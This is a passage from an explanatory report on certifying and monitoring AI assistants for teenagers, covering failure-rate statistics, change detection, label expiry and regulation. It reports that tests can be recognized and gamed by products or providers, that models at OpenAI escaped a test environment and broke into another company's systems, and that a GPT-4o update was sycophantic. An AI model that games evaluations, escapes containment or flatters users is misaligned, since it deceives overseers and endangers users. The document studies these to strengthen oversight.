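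But that doesn't require an identity check for everyone. A company could use the device flag where there is one, predict age where there isn't, and ask for proof only from people who want to leave the teen version. ITIF's objections would still apply, but to far fewer people. To judge whether the tradeoff is worth it, the public would need the error rates, which OpenAI had not published at launch.

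### What the label certifies now

If a teen version earned a good rating, the rating would apply to the configuration the raters tested. The institute tested mostly text chat on US accounts with the default settings. It did not test voice mode, image generation or group chats, and a later update could change even the parts it did test.

The rating would also apply only to teenagers using that version. Teenagers placed in the adult version raise the company's overall failure rate for teenagers, as the vulnerable group did in the earlier example. Suppose the teen version fails in 0.1 percent of teenagers' conversations, the adult version fails in 2 percent, and every teenager has the same number of conversations. If the company places 90 percent of teenagers correctly, the overall rate is about 0.29 percent, nearly three times the rate measured by testing the teen version alone. To promise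 an overall rate below 0.2 percent, the company would have to place about 95 percent of teenagers correctly.

A rater can certify the teen version without knowing how many teenagers the company correctly assigns to it, but needs that number to judge how safe the product is for teenagers in general. The label should therefore tell parents how to check which version their child has. ChatGPT's account settings show whether it treats the user as under 18, so a label could read: "Applies only to accounts that ChatGPT lists as under 18, with the default safeguards on."

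## How monitoring can show that a label no longer holds

Updates and new users can make an accurate label wrong, so someone has to keep collecting evidence about the failure rate and decide how many failures justify an alarm. Frequent checks make that decision harder.

### Four sources of evidence

| Source | Who can obtain it | What it tends to miss | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed test set, rerun on schedule | Anyone with an account | Harms outside the set, and changes in the user mix | None, since the users are invented |
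| Fresh tests by outsiders | Researchers, journalists and consumer groups | Gradual change, because each round of tests differs from the last | Usually none |
| Samples of real conversations | The company, or outsiders it lets in | Very rare harms, and users who keep their data out | High |
| Incident reports | Whoever receives them | Harms that nobody notices or reports | Depends on what people disclose |

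Because a fixed test set uses the same prompts each time, a change in the results must come from the product, the grading or chance. But repeated testing gets expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions a project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Paying psychiatrists to read the replies, which that project didn't have to do, would add to the cost.

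A product can also get worse without failing the tests. In 2025, infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's replies for weeks. According to Anthropic's analysis, quoted in Willison (2025), the company's evaluations didn't detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's public record of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had fixes in place by September 12. InfoQ (2026) reports similar trouble the next year with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, when neither internal evaluations nor staff's own use caught any of three faults.

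Outsiders can write new tests that include this month's slang or a newly popular trick, and they can also use real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI cut off old conversations after a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. They used this method to predict how often each kind of misbehavior would occur after release. Their predictions were off by a factor of about 1.75 on average with OpenAI's recent data, and about 2.4 with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. That is accurate enough to find a large problem, but not to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.2 percent.

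The same study found that, in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, the rate of a given misbehavior often varied more while one model was in service than it did between that model and the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. If changes in the mix of users explain the rest, a fixed test set would have missed variation that the real conversations revealed.

But even monitoring 1.3 million conversations can miss failures. OpenAI excluded users who don't let it use their data to improve its models, as well as Temporary Chats and conversations with attached files. A teenager who wants to hide a conversation might well use a Temporary Chat, which would keep it out of the sample. A sample of 1 million conversations also has about a 90 percent chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. ChatGPT's billion weekly users would encounter that failure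 about 100 times a week, even if each had only one conversation.

Incident reports are the most likely way to learn of such a rare failure. They don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar failures went unreported. A teenager who wanted a starvation diet and got one, for example, is unlikely to complain. The number of reports can also rise just because the news has covered an incident.

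### What privacy protection costs the monitor

Companies have good reasons to restrict access to conversations, but doing so makes failures harder to find. During the 2025 bugs, Anthropic's privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback.

In 2026 Anthropic let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study Claude conversations without seeing them. Anthropic believes these are the first public independent studies by outsiders of an AI company's own usage data. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the method. For each group, Claude read about 250,000 conversations and answered the researchers' questions about each one. The system then grouped similar answers and gave the researchers only descriptions and counts. Privacy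 specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and could not.

This is encouraging for privacy, but the system drops any group with too few users or conversations, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum substantially. A severe harm to a handful of children could therefore be missing from the results. Anthropic also removed descriptions of how users got around its safeguards, so outside researchers could learn that people had misused Claude but not how. The process was also slow. The conversations took place in April and May, and the appendix came out in August. A company could run such a system on its own data much more often.

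### Why repeating an ordinary test misleads

Statisticians often design a test so that it has a 5 percent chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. That may be acceptable for one test. If a rater runs an independent test every week for 20 weeks, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 percent.

After a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 93 percent. The rater could keep that chance below 5 percent over 20 tests by lowering each test's false-alarm rate to 0.25 percent. But each test would then need more conversations to detect the same problem, and the rater would have to decide in advance when to stop monitoring.

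Adding new conversations to the old ones and recalculating the result each time also inflates false alarms. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56 percent admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking if their results were significant. Each additional check is another opportunity for a striking result to appear by chance. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) accordingly lists ordinary p-values, the usual measure of significance, as invalid for continuous monitoring.

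### Checking after every conversation

Sequential testing lets a rater look at the results as often as they like. Ramdas and colleagues explain it as a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets, conversation by conversation, that the product fails too often. The odds are fair if the product fails exactly as often as the label allows. The gambler therefore can't expect to profit unless the label is wrong, so the more money they have, the stronger the evidence against the label.

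Suppose the label allows a failure rate of 0.1 percent, and the rater wants an alarm if the rate reaches 0.5 percent. The evidence starts at 1. After each conversation, the rater multiplies it by the probability of that result at the alarming rate, divided by its probability at the allowed rate:

- after a failure, 0.005 / 0.001 = 5
- after a clean conversation, 0.995 / 0.999 ≈ 0.996

The alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 20. One failure isn't enough, but two are if they come close together:

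| Failures so far | Most clean conversations at which the alarm still sounds |
|---|---|
| 2 | 55 |
| 3 | 456 |
| 4 | 857 |
| 5 | 1,259 |

If the true rate is 0.1 percent, the average multiplier is 0.001 × 5 + 0.999 × (0.995 / 0.999) = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. If the evidence reached 20 more than one time in 20, its average would exceed 1. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5 percent, however long the monitoring lasts.

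If the product fails in 0.5 percent of conversations from the start, the evidence takes about 890 conversations on average to reach 20. A rater who samples 100 conversations a day would therefore catch the problem in about nine days. The logarithm of the evidence rises by about 0.00406 per conversation on average and has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0. Dividing the two gives a lower figure, 3.0 / 0.00406 ≈ 740 conversations, because it assumes the evidence stops at exactly 20, while the last failure multiplies the evidence by five and usually takes it well past 20.

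Monitoring can miss smaller problems. One failure cancels out about 401 clean conversations, so the evidence against the label tends to grow only if the failure rate is above roughly 0.25 percent. A product that fails at 0.2 percent, twice the allowed rate, would probably never set off the alarm.

The rater can fix this by splitting the starting dollar between a bet on 0.5 percent and a bet on 0.2 percent. If the label is true, the total still has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. Catching a 0.5 percent rate takes up to about 170 more conversations, and catching a 0.2 percent rate takes about 10,000.

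The guarantee assumes that each sampled conversation has at most a 0.1 percent chance of failing, whatever happened in the earlier ones. Ten conversations with the same distressed teenager could all fail for the same reason and be enough to set off the alarm. Sampling users at random and taking one conversation from each is safer.

### Drift after a long clean record

The method is slower to detect that a product has deteriorated if the product had a long clean record. After 3,000 clean conversations, the evidence has shrunk to about 1/170,000. If the failure rate then jumps to 0.5 percent, new failures first have to offset that record, and the alarm takes about 3,850 conversations on average instead of 890.

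The CUSUM rule is a common way to keep a clean record from delaying a later alarm. Whenever the evidence falls below 1, the rater resets it to 1 before the next conversation. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extends the rule to a wider range of problems.

The drawback is a weaker guarantee about false alarms. Because the method restarts the evidence so often, a false alarm will eventually occur, and the rater can control only the average wait for one. Shin and colleagues show that an alarm threshold of 20 guarantees an average wait of at least 20 conversations, but that guarantee is almost useless. In this example, the average wait is about 11,500 conversations if the product fails at exactly the allowed rate. Even so, a rater who checks 1,000 conversations a day would get a false alarm roughly every 12 days on average.

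| Rule | False alarms | Average time to catch a 0.5% rate after 3,000 clean conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No reset, alarm at 20 | At most a 5% chance ever | About 3,850 conversations |
| Reset, alarm at 20 | One in about 11,500 conversations | Under 890 |
| Reset, alarm at 100,000 | At most one in 100,000 conversations on average | Under 3,000 |

The reset makes sense for a product whose company may change it without notice. If the company announces its updates, the rater could instead start a new count only after each update. But each new count has its own 5 percent chance of a false alarm, so after 20 updates the chance of at least one could again be as high as 64 percent.

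### Detecting silent changes

Counting failures is slow because failures are rare. Checking whether the model has changed at all can be much quicker. Researchers have developed several ways to do this through an API, mostly to find out whether a provider is serving the model it advertises.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a batch of replies from a provider with a batch from a trusted copy of the model. In 2024 they tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 per service. Eleven gave replies that differed statistically from those of the model Meta had released.

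Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues use only a fraction of the text, sending the single letter "x" and recording the probabilities the model assigns to the first word fragment of its reply. They checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None of the changes were in OpenAI's 19 services, and 34 involved models that anyone can download. Two of the providers they contacted declined to give details, and two didn't reply. The method works only where the API returns these probabilities, as it did for 23 percent of the services they could reach on one large marketplace.

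*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need the probabilities. It uses prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words. After even a tiny change to the model, one of the words stops appearing. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider confirmed in its public log that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one.

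A provider can also substitute another model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that when a provider did this for 20 percent of requests, Gao and colleagues' test raised an alarm only about 5 percent of the time, no more often than for an honest provider. *API-TAIL* (2026) does better by looking for individual replies that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to write. A substitute model produces a few such replies, while an honest change of settings tends to shift all the replies a little. But the tester needs a copy of the advertised model, so the method can't be used on ChatGPT or Claude.

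These methods don't show whether the product became more dangerous. New computer hardware can set them off, and they examine the API instead of the app. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) also warns that a pass applies only to the samples tested. The methods are most useful as a low-effort signal that it is time to test the app itself.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to what a rater needs. One of its examples is a regulator checking that a model still behaves like the version it certified. The old and new versions answer the same prompts, and a program scores each answer for one behavior, such as toxicity. The test uses a small neural network to update a measure of the evidence that the two sets of scores differ, and it raises an alarm when that measure reaches 20. The rater can also set a tolerance so that trivial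 differences don't trigger the alarm.

The researchers deliberately removed the safety training from three small models, to varying degrees. They also trained versions of one model further on ordinary tasks. The version trained on a mix that included describing code and detecting stereotypes became more toxic than one that someone had deliberately made less likely to refuse.

| Method | Replies per check | How often it detects a change |
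|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | About 250 | 77.4% of the time (median) for compressed or watermarked models |
| Chauvin and colleagues, using probabilities | 10, one fragment each | Accuracy score of 0.915 |
| Chauvin and colleagues, using tied words | 15, one fragment each | Accuracy score of 0.9 |
| *API-TAIL* | 200 | At least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with 10% of requests substituted |
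| Richter and colleagues | Up to 2,000 | Almost 80% of the time for the least altered versions of one model |

The accuracy score is the chance that the method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing would get 0.5. At the API prices the researchers assumed, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year using probabilities and $2.20 using tied words.

The rows aren't directly comparable, because each team tried to detect different changes. Richter and colleagues' test is the only one of the five that measures a behavior parents might care about, but it can miss a change confined to a few unusual prompts. A rater would also have to save the certified version's answers, since the company may withdraw that version.

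### When the judge is wrong

Judges' errors distort monitoring just as they distort a one-time test, and even a small bias matters when failures are rare. Suppose that a judge wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless conversations. A product that never fails then appears to fail at 0.5 percent, the rate the alarm is meant to detect, and the alarm sounds after about 890 conversations. If the judge instead misses half of all failures, a product that fails at 0.5 percent appears to fail at 0.25 percent. At that rate, evidence of failure hardly accumulates, so the alarm may not sound for a very long time.

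The wording of the judge's instructions can create such a bias. Anthropic warned its outside researchers that if they asked Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it would always find one, however minor. Anthropic recommended giving Claude the option to answer "nothing notable".

A person can correct false flags by reading every flagged conversation, since only a few per thousand conversations should be flagged. This intrudes on users' privacy, because a stranger reads what may be a child's most painful conversations. Missed failures are harder to find. If 0.25 percent of unflagged conversations are failures, a reviewer has to read about 400 to find one.

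Companies often replace an AI judge with a newer model, which can make the measured failure rate jump even though the product hasn't changed. Williams and colleagues avoided this by using the same grading procedure before and after release. A rater who wants a better judge should have it regrade some of the old conversations, to see how much of the jump comes from the change of judge.

### When the product recognizes the test

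A developer can train its model on a leaked test set, and a dishonest provider could use a safer model to answer any prompt that looks like a test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore calls for test prompts that the provider can't distinguish from ordinary traffic.

Many tests are easy to spot. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether various conversations were tests or real use. It classified as tests at least 98.9 percent of the conversations in each group of standard tests, but only 5.38 percent of the real ones. Many of the tests were recognizable because they contained exam-style questions or requests for specially named files, so a well-written teenage persona should be harder to recognize. But an account that asks the same 100 questions every Monday would stand out even if each question sounded natural.

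The rater can keep the prompts secret, spread them over many accounts and replace some of them regularly. New prompts may be harder than the old ones, which would look like drift. To rule this out, the rater should run the old and new prompts on the same version of the product before retiring the old ones.

### Harms that no single conversation shows

An assistant that tells a lonely teenager "I'm always here for you" once has not obviously failed, but most parents would say it had failed if it said so every night for six months while the teenager stopped seeing friends. A monitor that samples one conversation per user could pass any of those replies. Williams and colleagues' graders assessed only the last reply in each sampled conversation. Anthropic's pilot drew a new random sample for each study, which makes it harder to identify people but also means nobody followed a user over time.

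To detect such harms, the rater has to count users instead of conversations, for example by measuring the share of teenagers who become more dependent on the assistant over a month. The same sequential test would work, with each teenager's month counting as one result. But somebody would have to link each teenager's conversations over weeks, and the combined record reveals far more than any single conversation. Anthropic says it would revisit its privacy analysis before supporting such research.

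Families could instead volunteer to share a teenager's conversations for a few months. This solves the consent problem, but teenagers may confide less in the assistant if they know a researcher will read their conversations. Those who are hiding the most are also the least likely to volunteer.

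## Rules for renewing, narrowing or withdrawing a label

Warnings about a labeled product protect users only if someone has to act on them. A rater can decide in advance what will happen to a label when its evidence gets old, stops applying or shows problems with the product. The rater has five main tools for this, and most labels would need several of them.

| Tool | Who acts | On what evidence | How fast |
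|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The rater, who must retest or let the label lapse | A new round of tests | On a fixed date |
| Re-rating trigger | The company, by reporting a change, or whoever runs the monitoring | An update, a serious incident or a rise in failures | Days to weeks |
| Change approved in advance | The company, within limits the rater has set | The company's own test results | As soon as the tests pass |
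| Public status register | The rater | The current state of the evidence | Minutes, for an online label |
| Suspension | The rater, the app store or a regulator | A confirmed severe failure, or missing evidence | Hours to weeks |

### Expiry dates and retests

An expiry date works even if nobody has noticed a problem. Suppose a company updates its assistant every month, each update has a 3 percent chance of pushing the failure rate above the label's limit, and the fault remains until a full test finds it. A label that never expires then has about a two-in-three chance of being false after three years. With a full test every year, the label is false about 17.5 percent of the time, and with one every quarter, about 6 percent.

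AIUC-1 is a certification standard for the AI agents that businesses use for tasks such as answering customers. A certificate lasts 12 months, but the agent must undergo technical tests at least every three months to keep it. The standard's owner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also offers insurance for agents, so it has a reason to want accurate tests, since inaccurate ones lead to badly priced policies. But AIUC-1 doesn't certify that a product suits 13-year-olds.

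Quarterly testing would be hard to copy for a teen label because Common Sense Media's tests of therapy apps took 15 weeks, longer than a quarter. A rater could run automated tests every quarter and have experts repeat the full assessment once a year, provided the automated tests find the same failures as the experts.

The rater also has to do the retests it promises. TRUSTe, a company that awarded privacy seals to websites, told the public that it recertified every seal holder annually. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled the case for $200,000 and agreed not to misrepresent its certification process.

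The FTC's case was about missed reviews, so it doesn't show that the unreviewed sites had broken their privacy promises. But those sites displayed the same seal as the reviewed ones, so visitors couldn't tell which sites had missed that year's review. The FTC acted about eight years after the first missed review, which is far too slow for an assistant that changes every month.

When TRUSTe missed a review, the seal stayed in place. A rating authority can avoid this problem by making labels expire automatically unless the rater renews them.

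Reviewing a label on time doesn't help much if the standard is lax. In 2006 the economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites certified by TRUSTe with others, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and unwanted software. About 5.4 percent of the certified sites were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5 percent of all sites tested.

Edelman attributed this to adverse selection. A dubious site gains more from a seal than a site people already trust, so dubious sites are more likely to apply, and a lenient certifier approves them. SiteAdvisor didn't measure whether a site followed its own privacy policy, which was closer to what TRUSTe certified. The finding is therefore better evidence that the seal misled people who took it as a general sign of trustworthiness than that certified sites broke their privacy policies. The problem wasn't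 common to all seals, since sites with a seal from BBBOnline, a stricter program, were no worse than average.

Adverse selection could affect assistants too. The makers of an "AI girlfriend" app have more to gain from a "safe for teens" mark than the makers of a well-known math tutor. If such an app wrongly received the mark because the test questions were easy, retesting it every year with the same questions would only renew a mark it shouldn't have.

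### Changes approved in advance

A company that wants to fix a filter next week can't wait for an annual review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a way to approve some updates to AI medical devices before anyone makes them. Congress wrote this into law in December 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance for AI devices two years later. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with three parts:

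1. A description of the planned changes. The maker of software that detects strokes might plan to retrain it on images from new types of scanner.
2. A protocol for making and testing the changes, including the data, the tests and the scores the new version has to reach.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can release the changes described in it without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and each new version passes the manufacturer's own tests. A significant change outside the plan still needs a new application.

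The third part would have been useful for GPT-4o's April 2025 update, whose components had looked beneficial individually. But the approach suits stroke software better than assistants. Retrained stroke software still answers the same question, and doctors can find out whether its answers were right. A new model could change any of an assistant's replies to any user, so nobody could write a specific list of effects to test for.

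A plan for an assistant could reasonably cover new crisis phone numbers, additions to a list of blocked sites, or stricter time limits. It could also cover a filter for a single subject, if the protocol included harmless questions that the filter should let through.

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for "high-risk" AI systems. Before release, these systems must go through a conformity assessment, which checks whether they meet the Act's requirements. They need another assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the start don't count as substantial modifications.

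The provider must also collect data on the system's performance throughout its life. It must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if someone has died. If an outside body issues a certificate, it lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and that body can suspend or withdraw it. Four years would be a long time for an assistant, which would get about 20 major updates in that period if it were updated as often as GPT-4o.

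Most general assistants don't fall under these rules. The Act's high-risk list covers uses such as grading students, screening job applicants and judging creditworthiness, along with some AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices. It covers a chatbot that a school uses to grade exams, but not one that explains fractions to a teenager at home. Companies that make general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, but these don't include certifying a chatbot for an age group.

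The high-risk rules were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2, 2026, but in 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone this to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### What a change does to the evidence

A trigger is useful only if the rater knows which tests to repeat. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a register that records, for each piece of evidence, the exact configuration tested, a review date and the components the evidence depends on. When a component changes, the effect depends on how large the change is and how much the evidence relied on that component:

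| How much the evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Moderately | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing approval until a stated deadline, but can't justify extending it to new users or uses. If evidence is marked "invalid", the claim it supported becomes unresolved again, which Srivastava stresses is not the same as safe.

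A homework assistant's label might rely on tests of its crisis replies and of a parental time limit. The crisis replies depend critically on the model, while the time limit depends on it only slightly. If the operator installs a new model, the crisis evidence becomes invalid, but the evidence for the time limit only needs review, so the rater doesn't have to start over.

A company might be tempted to list few dependencies. Srivastava discourages this by requiring a retest after any change larger than a patch if the record lists no dependencies. An approval also can't outlast the evidence it depends on, so if the crisis tests expire in March, a label that relies on them must expire by then too.

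OpenAI might have recorded its April 2025 update to GPT-4o as minor. The default rules still call for a retest after a minor change to a critical component, but OpenAI would have rerun its existing tests, none of which measured sycophancy. At xAI, probably nobody would have entered the accidental change to Grok's instructions in the register. The register therefore needs software that detects changes automatically, as well as tests for relevant behaviors such as sycophancy.

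The register also doesn't model the accumulation of small patches, and Srivastava leaves it to each organization to set a limit.

The proposal is more specific than most about narrowing an approval. Besides full approval, it allows four decisions: restrict the product to stated conditions, refer the decision to a higher authority, repair and retest the product, or stop it. When evidence about a severe harm is missing or bad, a restriction must specify a safeguard outside the model that stops the harm from reaching people, and there must be evidence that the safeguard works. Offering the product to only 5 percent of users doesn't qualify, because those users still face the same danger.

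Suppose tests show that an assistant's memory feature reinforces delusions in teenagers. Switching memory off in the software for every teen account could satisfy this rule, if the rater checks that it is off. The label would then change from "13+" to "13+ with memory off", so the many users who only want homework help could keep using the product. Adding "do not reinforce delusions" to the system prompt would not satisfy the rule, because the model may ignore it.

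Srivastava, an independent researcher, says nobody has tested the method in practice. The worked example is an invented agent that issues refunds, and the time limits and categories are illustrative. The register's main advantage is that a company must write down its assumptions before an update, when it has less reason to adjust them to suit the result.

### Suspension and public registers

The ESRB revoked the rating of *San Andreas* 12 days after opening its investigation. That was fast enough for a game sold on discs, but the bad version of GPT-4o lasted only about four or five days, and Grok's faulty instructions lasted 16 hours. A board working at the ESRB's speed would have suspended both labels after the faults were gone. Only the operator can stop a fault within hours, so a label should require the operator to monitor the product and be able to restore the last tested version.

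A rater can suspend a label much faster for missing evidence than for harm. If the company misses its quarterly report, the rater only has to check that the deadline has passed, but proving that an assistant endangers teenagers requires test results that the company will probably dispute.

Alarms about harm need more care, since a company could lose many customers over a false one. When a sequential test raises an alarm, the rater could mark the label "under review" and immediately test a larger batch of new conversations. For a label that allows a failure rate of 0.1 percent, the rater tests 2,000 independent conversations and suspends the label if at least six fail. A product that fails at exactly the allowed rate has less than a 2 percent chance of suspension in this second test, and one that fails at 0.5 percent has about a 93 percent chance. At 1,000 conversations a day, the second test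 takes two days.

The public has to be able to see when a label has been renewed, narrowed or withdrawn. A sticker on a box can't be updated, but a label on a store page can link to a register that shows the tested version and configuration, the date of the last full test and the label's current status. TRUSTe's missed reviews would have been obvious if every seal had shown the date of its last review. For many high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act similarly requires a database entry with the system's status and the expiry date of any certificate.

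Few parents will check a register, but parental controls could do so automatically. The controls that now block apps rated above 13+ could also stop new downloads of an app whose label is suspended.

Existing users are harder to deal with because a sudden shutdown could hurt a teenager who relies on the assistant for company, even if the assistant is partly to blame for that reliance. It would usually be better to switch off the dangerous feature and notify the parents, and to shut the assistant down completely only if no narrower restriction works.

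Penalties can also delay repairs. After its deadline of January 31, 2026, Apple refused updates from developers who had not answered its new age-rating questions. This gave developers a good reason to answer, but it held up any safety fixes in those updates. A rater should suspend the claim on the label but still let the company repair the product.

### Assessors inside the company

All of these rules depend on knowing that something has changed, which is often hard for people outside the company to see. Companies could address this by letting outsiders work within the company.

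*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) recommends that developers give independent evaluators roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. Regulators already inspect banks, nuclear plants and meat producers on site. The assessments would run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. A serious incident or material change would prompt a separate investigation.

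There have been two trials of this arrangement:

- In March 2026 a staff member of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems with which Anthropic monitors its own AI agents, and found several unknown vulnerabilities.
- In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The investigators couldn't query the model involved. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

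Since then, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such assessors. But the trials and the recommendations concern the risks of AI that a company uses internally, and the assessors didn't check whether ChatGPT or Claude suits teenagers.

The same access would still solve several of a label's problems. An assessor could compare the live system prompt with the certified one every day. In April 2025, an assessor at OpenAI could have heard expert testers say that the new GPT-4o felt slightly off, and asked why the company had no test for what they had noticed. An assessor could also sample real conversations under the company's own privacy controls, although Anthropic's engineers found in 2025 that such controls can hide faults even from staff.

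An assessor on site has little direct power. Charnock and colleagues propose that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body, and to a government body in particularly serious cases where other mechanisms have failed. The company could redact sensitive information from a report, but not findings it merely disliked. These measures would not stop an update due tomorrow. To do that, the rules would have to let the assessor change the label's status in the public register.

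Companies may also reasonably worry that visiting assessors could see trade secrets unrelated to the assessment, and that their findings could lead to lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising assessors, limiting what they can take off site, and requiring a waiting period before they can work for a competitor. Assessors who spend years in the same office may also grow sympathetic to the people they assess, so a rater should replace them from time to time.

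### France: an examination or a research program?

On November 10, 2026, a commission of nine experts gave French President Emmanuel Macron a report on generative AI and human vulnerabilities. Its 18 recommendations include a stricter rule, under which consumer systems would need a multidisciplinary risk evaluation before going on the market, according to Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026).

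It is less clear whether products would have to keep passing. Xinhua's account mentions only entry to the market. Le Fil IA's *Pour rester en France, ChatGPT et Gemini pourraient devoir passer un examen* (2026) reports that the condition would also apply to staying on the market, as with medicines, and that professional tools would be exempt. The article is weak evidence, because AI agents wrote it from another outlet's report and the site published it without a human reading it first.

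For assistants, whether the rule covers only entry to the market or also staying on it matters more than the first evaluation. ChatGPT and Gemini are already on the French market. If the rule covered only entry, the government would have to decide whether each new model counts as a new product. If new models didn't count, an assistant could pass once and then change completely. If the rule also covered staying on the market, the evaluator could require new evidence after any important change.

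Macron had promised something similar the day before. La Télé's *Macron veut interdire l'IA aux enfants en cas de risque* (2026) reports that he said AI companies would accept "the principle of a pre-audit and a pre-certification", with a study of their models before children could use them. The occasion was a charter that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic were to sign at the Paris Peace Forum.

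In July 2026, 100 organizations called for "precertification", which 5Rights Foundation's *100 organisations call for mandatory safety testing of AI used by children* describes as a duty on companies to demonstrate that systems affecting children are safe before bringing them to market. A company that failed to do so would presumably have to keep its product off the market.

The charter appears to be much weaker. On the French presidency's website, the headings of *Charte d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026) list a preamble, common principles and a joint commitment to independent research, with two annexes on how the research is organized and on evaluation methods. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* also describes shared principles, a research program and safeguards for its independence. Neither the headings nor OpenAI's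 summary mentions certification.

Le Courrier de France's *Enfants et IA* (2026) reports that the word "certification" doesn't appear in the charter, and that the companies themselves do the testing before release, "when relevant". The newspaper is written entirely by an AI, so its reading of the charter deserves some caution, but it fits the headings and OpenAI's account.

The charter therefore differs greatly from the announcement. Certification requires a body that can refuse it, and a company that decides when its own tests are relevant can hardly be that body for its own products. Before the signing, the presidency said the commitments included independent evaluations of systems on the market and access to models' data. These could help to check products after release, but an evaluation affects a label only if someone has to act on the result.

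The research could still be useful, because a future certifier would need ways to measure AI's effects on children. OpenAI is giving $2 million, partly to develop such measurements, and says the researchers will control their own conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive results. The presidency said it wanted the charter to inform national and European legislation.

### Independent audits in US state law

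Some American legislators have tried to make outside checks compulsory. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers of the most advanced models to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. The law is about catastrophic risks and doesn't single out children's products, so a company could pass its audit and still offer an assistant that is unsuitable for a 13-year-old.

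An early version of SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, required operators to undergo regular third-party audits. Legislators removed that requirement before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October 2025. From July 2027, operators will instead report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on matters such as their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure that again included independent audits, this time of child safety, with reports to the attorney general.

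An annual audit has the same weakness as an annual expiry date, because the product may change many times before the next one. The audit's scope matters even more. A label needs evidence from product tests, which would show whether the assistant recognizes a suicidal teenager. A legislature that requires only "an independent audit" may instead get a compliance audit, which might confirm that the company has a written crisis procedure and has trained its staff to follow it.

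### Delay, cost and independence

Companies' best argument against strict re-rating rules is that such rules delay safety fixes. Suppose an assistant fails in 0.5 percent of conversations, and an update should cut this to 0.1 percent. At 10 million conversations a week, each week of delay causes about 40,000 avoidable failures if the update works.

But the update might make things worse. If there is a 10 percent chance that it raises the failure rate to 2 percent, the expected rate after release is

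0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29 percent.

That is still well below 0.5 percent, so the company should release the update without waiting for the rater. Waiting is better only if the chance that the update makes things worse is above about 21 percent. The company can also limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it to a small share of users first and watching for problems.

The old label still shouldn't cover the new version, but the register can list that version as "update under review" while the rater tests it. Companies might dislike this status, but it is accurate, and an ordinary improvement would carry it for only a few days if the rater works quickly. The case for releasing before testing is much weaker for updates that add a feature or make the assistant more engaging, because users lose little by waiting.

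The cost of repeated testing is harder to avoid. *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the institute has an annual budget of $20 million. If it spent everything on rating 100 products four times a year, it would have $50,000 for each assessment. DeepSee found 4,346 store listings for companion apps alone. Split among them, the same budget would provide about $4,600 each per year, which clinicians reading thousands of messages would quickly use up.

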